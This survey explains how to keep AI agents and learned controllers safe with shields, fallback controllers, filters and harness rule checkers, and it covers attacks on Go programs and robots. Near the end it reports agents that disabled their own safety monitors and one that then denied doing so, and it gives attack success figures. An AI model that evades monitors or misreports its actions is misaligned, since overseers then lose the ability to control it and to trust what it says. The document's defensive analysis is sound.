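Language models have no such layout. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) searched several of them for plans about text they had not yet written, and distinguished information that a probe can detect from information that changes the output when researchers alter it. Strong probe results did not reliably indicate a plan that the model used, and such plans appeared only in models of particular sizes and designs. A language model's chain of thought is much easier to follow, but it too may not cause the model's actions.

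## Can a small checked component keep an unchecked policy safe?

A small program can enforce a safety property on a policy that nobody can read or verify, as long as the program can override every action and always has a safe one to substitute. Developers then don't need to trust the policy, but they still need to trust the program, its model of the surroundings and its estimate of the current situation. They can also train the policy to avoid harm, but this usually only makes violations rarer.

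### Training a policy to keep its costs down

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Constrained reinforcement learning* also assigns a cost to unsafe events and limits the average cost:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

R(π) is the average total reward of the policy π over many runs, C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit. Suppose the warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second in the marked zone, and d is 25. A policy meets the limit if it spends 25 seconds there in every run, but also if it stays out for 99 runs and spends 2,500 seconds there in the hundredth. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, counts a policy as safe if its average cost per run is below 25.

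Such limits make sense for battery use but not for collisions, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong argue in *SB-TRPO* (2025). A limit of zero would protect every run, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel out. However, training does not reliably reach zero. Lagrangian methods, a common type, maximise

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and raise the penalty λ while the cost is above the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may break the constraint while λ is still adjusting. When the limit is zero, λ can never come down again, so a high starting value can produce a policy that achieves very little. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead changes the policy in small steps that should keep the estimated cost within the limit. If no such step exists, it reduces the cost and ignores the reward.

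Wagner and colleagues compared eleven methods on simulated robots, with a target cost of zero. The table gives some results for a car that drives to a series of goals among hazards.

| Method | Average reward | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 6.1 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.6 | 45% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 66% |
| CPO | −0.9 | 82% |
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 89% |

No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and the safest ones earned negative rewards. SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own method, aims for only part of the possible cost reduction at each update, which leaves room to improve the reward. They recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

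### How to build a shield

A shield is a small checked component meant to keep an unchecked policy safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to calculate one. Its example is an agent that learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

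1. Write the property in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". G(level > 0) therefore means that the tank never runs dry, and G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) means that a valve that closes stays closed for two more steps.
2. Build an abstract model that allows everything the surroundings might do but omits irrelevant detail. Here, up to 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.
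3. Calculate the set W of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Start with W₀, all the states that do not yet break the property, and repeatedly remove states that have no reliable action: Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action leads into Wₖ whatever the surroundings do }. W is what remains when no more states drop out.
4. In each state, allow only the actions that lead into W whatever the surroundings do.

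For the tank, the combined model has 602 states, and calculating the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank from 94. If the agent closes the valve, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

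Under such a shield, a run that starts in W stays in W, as with the region that a barrier certificate describes. This holds for any policy because the calculation doesn't use the policy.

The same reasoning applies to a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Suppose it travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so at this speed W contains all distances of 10 metres or more. One half-second step at full speed covers 5 metres. At 17 metres from the obstacle, the shield allows that step, which leaves 12 metres. At 14 metres the shield brakes, because the step would leave only 9. At 9 metres the vehicle would not have hit anything yet, but no action could prevent a collision.

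### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. At 14 metres, a shield that acts beforehand would offer the policy a list containing only "brake". A shield that acts afterwards would let the policy choose "continue" and then replace it with "brake".

A shield that corrects actions after the policy chooses them works even with a finished network that cannot take a list of allowed actions as input. But a policy that learns under such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose the policy chooses "continue" and the shield brakes instead. If training credits "continue" with the reward that followed from braking, the two actions look equally good. Training can penalise the rejected choice instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may still remain in the final policy. The shield therefore has to stay on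 after training.

In their simulation of a car driving round a block, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. They also shielded a network that played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not lower the network's performance.

That shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's software, so it did not have to interpret the screen. A real vehicle has no such source, so engineers who want to shield an end-to-end policy have to add a separate perception component. This brings back some of the modular design, but only for the quantities in the safety property.

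### A checked fallback controller

The *Simplex architecture*, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines an unchecked controller with a simpler, checked fallback controller and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The fallback does not have to be able to do the unchecked controller's job. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

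The hardest part is deciding when to switch, because the fallback must still have enough time and space to work. One solution is to run a reachability analysis while the vehicle drives, and switch if the reachable set overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. For systems with several components, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes deriving each switching rule from assume-guarantee contracts.

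Traditional Simplex designs never return control to the main controller after switching to the fallback. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control once it is safe to do so, and retrains the main controller, a neural network, on the situations that caused the switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. A program accepts a new command only after checking a complete escape plan that would follow it, and otherwise carries out the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

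Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a fallback when the equations of motion are unknown. Their program learns a model of the system's motion and estimates the model's uncertainty. Before each action, it predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and then handed control to the fallback. It allows the action if every likely outcome stays safe and ends in a region where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. If the chance of error is at most 1 in 10,000 at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying safe.

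The table gives average rewards in four simulated tasks, with the share of safe runs in brackets.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart at a set speed without dropping a pole | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Driving up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Reaching a target past an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
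| Reaching a place within a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |

The amount of reward given up for safety varied greatly between tasks. On the cart task, the shielded agent earned about a fifth as much reward as the agent trained with CPO, which was safe in 98 per cent of runs. On the speed-limit task, it lost none. The shielded agent also had the advantage of starting with a working fallback and a safe region that the researchers had calculated. These figures come from the end of training, and some violations occurred earlier, while the model was still inaccurate.

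On a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the policy at every step. The robot earned all 1,000 points available for staying upright, but all its actions came from the fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overrides to the difficulty of finding a good fallback and a large enough safe region for a complex robot.

### Shields that allow some risk

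If a robot has even a tiny chance of slipping in any direction, a strict shield may forbid almost every action. A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the agent, making the safest possible choices afterwards, would stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action is safe enough, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a list of each action's possible outcomes, without their probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability as the agent learns, and recalculate the shield after every 1,000 runs. If an action carries a risk of between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a pessimistic shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it.

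In one test, an agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Without a shield, it took the dangerous road, earning an average reward of 9.57 and ending up in an unsafe state in 40.1 per cent of runs. A pessimistic shield with θ = 0.05 that looked 100 steps ahead (h = 100) eliminated the violations but reduced the reward to 5.12. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer made no difference, because they did not detect the danger in time.

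In another test, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, it earned a reward of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2 per cent of runs. A shield that knew the true probabilities reduced crashes to 4.5 per cent and the reward to 19.86. With a shield that had to estimate the probabilities, the crash rate was similar but the reward fell to 8.27. About half of the lost reward was therefore due to uncertainty about the probabilities, which better data could reduce.

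The shield applies the 5 per cent limit afresh in each state and doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, so the risk over a whole run can exceed 5 per cent. On an aircraft task, where the shield usually found no action safe enough, 8.3 per cent of runs were unsafe. Pessimism did not help there. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it on that route because unexplored alternatives looked riskier.

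### Filters that change an action as little as possible

Shields often choose from a short list of actions, whereas a robot arm can move at any speed in any direction. A *barrier-function filter* finds the action u closest to the policy's choice, u₀, that satisfies the condition for a control barrier function h:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to (rate of change of h under u) ≥ −αh.

Let h be an arm's distance from an obstacle in metres, and let α be 2 per second. The arm may then approach at no more than 2h metres per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged at 0.8 metres, where the limit is 1.6 m/s. At 0.3 metres the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s, so the arm slows smoothly instead of stopping suddenly. This h works only if the arm can change speed almost instantly. For the braking vehicle, h would have to depend on the speed v, for example as the distance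 minus v²/10.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies such a filter to π₀.₅, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Depth sensors build a map of the occupied space, and the program calculates h from this map while the robot works. On a set of simulated tasks, the filter raised the rate of collision avoidance from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot also completed more tasks. The proof of safety assumes that the map encloses every obstacle and that the arm follows the commanded speeds closely enough.

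### Checking a certificate while the system runs

A filter is only as reliable as its barrier function, and verifying a large neural barrier function over the whole state space can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it only where the system might soon go. At each step, their program encloses all the states the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its commands. If the enclosure contains an unsafe state, the program searches the enclosure for the boundary of the certified region and checks the barrier function's conditions there, one linear piece of the ReLU network at a time. A failed check triggers the fallback.

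This greatly reduces the work, because the number of points needed to cover a path does not multiply with each added dimension, as it does for a grid. The program must enclose more than one path, but it still does not have to cover most of the space.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. After two hours, a conventional verifier had not finished checking a certificate network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The run-time check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

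The run-time check finds more faults when it looks further ahead. The conventional verifier had shown that a network with 16 layers was not a valid certificate. In 323 runs with this network, the run-time check gave a warning in 5 when it looked four seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of these warnings may concern states the satellite would never have reached. Near the boundary, the program also has more pieces to check, and the fallback may not have enough time to act. Unlike a proof before launch, this method may not reveal a faulty certificate until the satellite is already on its way.

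### Wrong models and wrong measurements

All these methods depend on a model of the surroundings. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². It now needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the shield still allows another step at full speed when the obstacle is 17 metres away. The vehicle then starts braking 12 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 2 m/s.

An error in the measured distance can be worse. If the sensor reads 15 metres when the true distance is 13, the shield allows a step that leaves only 8 metres. Even on a dry road, the vehicle then hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

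Engineers can allow for both errors by making the shield brake whenever the measured distance is below 5 + 12.5 + 2 = 19.5 metres, instead of 15. But if the shield also has to allow for ice, on which the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², the threshold rises to 57 metres. A shield that allows for a wider range of conditions makes the vehicle brake earlier in all of them, unless the vehicle can detect which condition applies.

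*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for errors more precisely. It estimates a set of possible transition probabilities from samples and requires safety under the worst of them. The resulting shield permits every policy that meets this requirement, and the reward increases as more samples narrow the set. Such methods deal with uncertain probabilities, but events missing from the model are harder to handle. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield stops restricting the agent once the environment does something the model rules out, so engineers would need a separate alarm for such cases.

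### How much caution is necessary

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. Their ideal filter changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe region. A policy trained and deployed with this filter can earn as much reward as the best safe policy. In their simulations, there were no safety violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as without the filter. A shield can also make learning easier. In a grid game from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent never learned to avoid a pursuer, while a shielded one could concentrate on the task.

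The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best *safe* policy, so it does not guarantee recovering the extra reward from the dangerous road. It also requires the exact safe region, which is very hard to calculate for systems with many state variables. Neither shield was ideal in the cart and gravity tasks, so the large losses there do not contradict the theorem.

Adding a filter to a finished policy can cause further problems. The policy may keep outputting an action that the filter blocks, so the system moves back and forth at the edge of the safe region. The filter can also push a robot into positions that the policy's training demonstrations did not cover, where it performs poorly. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations before training.

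### Harms outside the property

A shield prevents only the harm its property describes. An earlier filter for robot arms protected only the gripper, so the elbow could still hit something. Wilkinson and colleagues extended the protection to the whole arm and any object it holds, but their filter would not stop the robot from pouring water onto a laptop. The braking shield likewise does not account for a lorry close behind, although sudden braking makes a rear collision more likely.

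A shield cannot prevent even the harm it covers if the run starts outside the safe set. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the vehicle at 10 m/s, braking can only reduce the force of the impact. Engineers can include such events in the model, but the vehicle then has to slow down wherever its view is short, to no more than about 6.8 m/s with 8 metres of clear view. They have to decide which events to include before they calculate the shield, just as the developers of an office assistant have to decide which tool calls their rules will cover.

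## What can be verified about an agent built on a language model?

Developers can prove that an agent's harness will never execute a tool call that breaks the rules, whatever the large language model requests. Nobody can yet prove anything useful about which tool call the model will choose. The harness works like a shield for a robot, but this approach is often easier to apply to tool calls because each one names an exact function, recipient and file, whereas a robot has to estimate its position. The harder problems are writing the right rules and getting a blocked agent to finish its work in a permitted way.

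### A proof that leaves the model out

Suppose the office assistant must never send a file out of the company without prior approval. Its harness keeps a record r of everything it has done. Before it carries out an action a, it runs a program, check(r, a), which answers "allow" or "refuse". The developers then have to prove two statements:

- The empty record breaks no rule.
- For every record r and every action a, if r breaks no rule and check(r, a) answers "allow", then r with a added breaks no rule either.

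Therefore, no run ever breaks a rule, by the same step-by-step reasoning as for a barrier certificate. The proof covers every possible action, so it holds for any model, even one an attacker controls. Developers can also install a newer model without repeating the proof. Moon and Varshney verified their small harness this way.

The check for the file rule can be very simple. The harness keeps a list of approved files and sends only files on that list. It adds a file to the list only when the user presses a button that the model cannot press.

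The harness also has to recognise every way a file can leave. This is easy if the assistant's only outgoing tool is "send file f to recipient p". With a general command line, the assistant could also upload the file, hide it in a web address or write a program that sends it next week. The check would then have to determine what any program might do, so giving the assistant a few narrow tools makes the proof far more feasible.

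### Writing the rule and checking a trace

Rules about the order of events need temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank's shield. Besides G ("always"), the file rule needs U: p U q means that q happens at some point and p is true at every step before it. For a file f, the rule is

(¬send(f) U approve(f)) ∨ G ¬send(f).

Either the assistant doesn't send f until the user has approved it, or it never sends f. Without the part after ∨, an assistant would break the rule whenever the user never approved a file, even if the assistant never sent it.

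A *trace* is a list of the steps in a run. A monitor can check this one while storing only a single yes or no for each file:

| Step | Event | Budget approved? | Salary list approved? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant opens the budget | No | No | Allowed |
| 2 | User approves the budget | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 3 | Assistant sends the budget | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 4 | Assistant tries to send the salary list | Yes | No | Refused |

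The trace would still satisfy the formula if the assistant pasted the salary list into the budget between steps 2 and 3, even though the user never saw the version that was sent. To prevent this, the approval has to apply to one exact version of the file, and preferably to one recipient.

### Traces, graphs and code

How an agent represents its plan affects how much a program can check in advance. Dantas and colleagues describe agents that alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. These agents produce a trace as they go, so a monitor can check only one action at a time.

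Other agents follow a graph in which the developer has fixed which steps can come after which. A program can then check every path before deployment. To check the file rule, it deletes the approval step and tests whether any path still leads to the sending step. AgentProof, one of the systems in the review, runs such checks in less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 steps. Of the 18 workflows its developers examined, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a rule about human approval. But most deployed agents plan as they work, so they have no complete graph to check.

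An agent can also write its plan as code. A verifier could then prove that a loop sends only approved files, however many files there are. Researchers have had language models write programs in Dafny, a language in which programs include statements of what the code should do and a verifier checks the code against them. One such system, DafnyPro, found correct proofs for 86 per cent of the problems in a benchmark.

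### Rules that a program checks before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules that a harness can enforce. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response. One example rule runs before any bank transfer and requires the user to confirm it if the recipient is outside the user's family. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider, though prompting the model does not guarantee any result.

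Wang and colleagues tested such rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those 58, the rules caught 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs to be harmless. The rules also stopped a simulated household robot from completing any of its hazardous tasks, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

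These results are so good partly because people wrote the rules for the same kinds of risk that appeared in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code and 71 per cent of the robot's hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) also used a language model to write the rules. The model translated an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access permissions that Amazon Web Services released. A program rejected drafts with errors or contradictions, and another language model judged whether each draft matched the instructions.

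Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 runs in which those checks had prevented every violation of the 23 rules, and the Cedar policy blocked 167 of the runs. They attribute this to its wider coverage, but the policy may also be too strict. The tasks in these runs were harmless, and the policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. The rules that applied most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and to ask for confirmation before any change. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the policy.

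Cedar also evaluates each request separately and stores nothing between requests. To enforce the file rule, the harness would have to record approvals and pass them to Cedar with each request, so this record would belong to the trusted part.

A language model could check the actions instead of a program, but it makes mistakes that a program would not. In *VerAct*, Nguyen ran 28,080 episodes with four language models and had a separate program check each proposed action against constraints such as medication limits. The agents succeeded in 80.1 per cent of the episodes and never broke a constraint. Guardrails based on generated code achieved only 15.4 per cent. When the language models checked their own actions, performance fell by 41 per cent. Confusion about time caused 62.9 per cent of the errors, and arithmetic 33.5 per cent.

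Any check is also limited to the information available when it runs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms. A program can check before the robot leaves that the plan avoids rest periods. It needs current information to know that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and it can check the robot's speed only while the robot is moving. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose three separate checks. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them hold together with probability at least

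p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

even if their failures are related. Three checks that each hold 99 per cent of the time give at least 97 per cent, while three that each hold 60 per cent of the time give no useful bound. One rule system can still work at more than one of these stages. For example, AgentSpec's driving rules respond to the current distance to the vehicle ahead.

### Proving that the policy is correct

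A rule written as a program can contain bugs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, therefore verify the program before the agent uses it. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot email outsiders" into a function p that allows or refuses an action. It also writes a contract for the function:

{C_pre} p {C_post}.

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when p starts, the conditions C_post hold when p finishes. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a verifier for Python programs. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's feedback to revise its work.

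On a benchmark of attacks, undefended agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash did what the attacker wanted in 51.9 per cent of attempts. With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded. The proof step probably contributed little to this result, because attacks had already stopped succeeding before Miculicich and colleagues added it, and a language model that judged each action also stopped them all. VeriGuard's advantage was that its agents completed 63.3 per cent of their tasks, compared with 40.2 per cent for agents with the language model judge.

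The response to a violation also made a large difference, as these averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash show:

| Response to a forbidden action | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the forbidden tool call within it | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the rule and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

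VeriGuard's proof covers the function but not the accuracy of its inputs. While the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in details such as an email's recipients. In one example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text identifies a recipient only by name, yet the extracted list contains an email address for her. A correct function could then approve a message based on an address the model had guessed. Developers can avoid this by taking the recipient directly from the tool call that the harness is about to run.

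### Errors in translating plans and rules

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) checked whole plans before execution. A language model translated each written plan into true-or-false facts and a list of actions that change them, and wrote the goal as a temporal formula. A *model checker*, a program that searches the possible runs for one that violates a formula, then decided whether the plan was valid.

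With GPT-5 as the translator, the formal checker's verdict was correct for 95.9 per cent of the plans, excluding the 6.9 per cent whose translations it could not read. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time and took a third as long. The formal method gives people a translation and a counterexample to inspect, but Ramani and colleagues found that some translations passed the check without fully capturing the plan.

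Such errors are easy to miss because a formula can be grammatically correct and still mean the wrong thing. In temporal logic, F means "eventually". A model might translate the file rule as

G(send(f) → F approve(f)),

which requires approval at some point after sending. The assistant could then send the salary list on Monday and ask for approval on Tuesday.

Dantas and colleagues report results from a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. Current models probably do better, since GPT-5 far outperformed GPT-4o in Ramani and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o's formal verdicts were correct for only 52 per cent of the plans it translated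 readably.

The evidence in this field is still weak. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies published since 2022. They rated nine main claims with GRADE, a scale for how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. They gave the lowest rating, "very low", to seven claims, including the translation figures and the perfect compliance that rule-based monitors achieved in narrow settings. The two claims rated "moderate" were that language models write grammatically valid formulas more than 90 per cent of the time and that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark.

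Even these ratings may be too high. Observational studies normally start at "low" under GRADE, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "high". One person selected the studies. Three of the researchers later repeated the search and mostly agreed on which studies to include, but found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

### Why blocking unsafe actions may not be enough

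The safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and without a violation, can be very low even when a checker blocks almost every unsafe action. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and tries one forbidden shortcut in each. The checker misses six of the shortcuts, and the agent completes those tasks unsafely. The checker blocks the other 94, after which the agent finds a permitted route in four tasks and gets stuck in 90. The safe success rate is therefore only 4 per cent. A perfect checker would barely raise it, but it would rise to 47 per cent if the agent found a permitted route after half of the 94 blocks.

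*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents used two small open models, and each model checked its own actions. With the larger model, the checker intercepted 94.1 per cent of forbidden actions in the retail tasks. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The table compares agents without a checker with agents whose checker knew the company's policy.

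| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Safely completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safely completed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

When Sah and colleagues added a checker, the safe success rate did not fall in any of the four settings, and it was already close to zero without one. The checker mostly failed to improve agents that were already unsafe, and the agents processed at least twice as much text with it. Dantas and colleagues list this result as evidence that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, though they grade the evidence "very low".

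Most of the tasks the larger model completed were unsafe because it invented information. In one conversation, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this as identification. Sah and colleagues report invented data in 93.7 per cent of this model's retail conversations, so the 94.1 per cent of actions that the checker intercepted can hardly include all such cases. They suggest a program should accept an identifier only if it appeared in the results of an earlier tool call. A harness can check this exactly, because it has the full record.

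Their harness also had a flaw that would invalidate any proof of safety. If the checker rejected three attempts in a row, the harness carried out the third anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 conversations and barely affected the results.

Giving the agent a permitted alternative seems to work better than blocking alone. Agent-C, another system in Dantas and colleagues' review, applies the rules while the language model is writing a tool call, so the model can complete only a permitted one. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Larger models may recover from blocks more often than the two that Sah and colleagues tested.

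### When checks do some of a planner's work

A small pilot study suggests that checks can provide some of the benefits of planning. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran an agent 47 times on five questions that each required four linked facts. They used a language model with eight billion parameters and claimed no formal guarantees.

Without checks, the agent gave no correct answers in ten attempts, with or without a planner. It kept searching until it reached a limit. Afoud and Wu then added simple programs that checked, for example, whether the answer to a "who" question was a person or an organisation. With these checks, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten attempts and declined to answer in the other two. When they added a planner to this version, it answered in only one of ten.

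The planner divided a budget of 12 steps among four subtasks, which left too few steps to retry a failed search. Mistakes also carried over from one subtask to the next. In one run, the agent picked the wrong navigator in the second subtask, and the third subtask produced the wrong explorer because it relied on that answer. The checks accepted every answer because each had the right form.

In informal runs with larger models, planning did help agents that had no checks. Afoud and Wu therefore call planning and verification partial substitutes. They suggest that a plan mainly gives an unchecked agent discipline, which simple checks provide more efficiently. Planning might become useful again with a check on how the subtasks fit together, which the pilot lacked. The checked agents also had a rule against repeating an action, and this rule alone may explain much of their improvement. These results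 concern task completion, so they do not show that such checks can replace a readable plan as evidence of safety.

### Checks that the agent cannot edit

All these guarantees depend on the check staying in place. The proof about the office assistant relies on the same program, check(r, a), running at every step. If the assistant can edit that program or the list of approved files, the proof may no longer apply after a single edit.

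In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened or disabled the systems that monitored them during routine coding work inside the company. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one of the agents then denied doing so. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the two cases among its most severe. OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

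Whichever explanation is right, developers can protect the check by running it as a separate program that the agent's account has no permission to change. The harness can also take no action whenever the check fails to respond, as Mondl and colleagues' harness does. The false denial is a reason to get the record of events from the harness instead of asking the agent.

Coding agents need this protection most, because monitoring settings are often files much like the ones they have to edit. If an agent's task is to improve the monitoring code itself, it can propose a change for someone else to review and install, and the harness can refuse that proposal like any other request.

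## Which designs give attackers the fewest ways in?

End-to-end policies have the fewest entry points, because an attacker can reach them only through their sensors or training. An attacker can also reach a modular agent through the connections between its parts, and a language-model agent through every document, tool result and message it reads. But a single entry point can be enough to take over an agent, so what an attacker can change through each one matters more than how many there are. Developers of language-model agents can now strictly limit what an attacker can change, though the agents then complete fewer tasks.

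### Opponents that a Go program had never met

In the board game Go, an attacker can influence an opponent only by making legal moves, but this can be enough to defeat even a very strong program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against KataGo, which plays far better than any person, and the attacker won more than 97 per cent of games. The attacker does not play Go well, but it steers the game towards unusual positions, typically with some of KataGo's stones in a ring, where KataGo makes blunders that a person would avoid. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

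KataGo searches ahead using the exact rules of Go, and a neural network judges the moves and positions. Unlike a pure end-to-end policy, it therefore has a planner and a perfect world model, but these did not protect it from the network's mistakes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker until it won 92 per cent of games. This took 8 per cent as much computing as the defence.
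- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games, after less than 5 per cent as much training.
- They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of image-processing network. It lost to the same kind of attack.

Searching further ahead made the final defender harder to beat, but even with 65,536 search steps per move, it lost 42 per cent of games to the last attacker from the nine rounds.

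These attackers could run the defender's network as often as they liked, which may be impossible against a private system. In other respects, Go should be easy to defend, because the attacker has few options and the defender is already superhuman. The results are a reason to be cautious about any defence whose only evidence is that it stops the known attacks.

### Sensors and interfaces in robots

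To mislead an end-to-end warehouse robot, an attacker has to alter what its cameras see or tamper with its training data. A modular robot has the same cameras, but an attacker can also target its stored map, the messages that carry position estimates, or the separate model file for each part. An attacker who can send false position messages does not need to fool a camera. Fixed limits like those in Alzahrani's portfolio agent would not help, because the robot would apply them to the wrong position.

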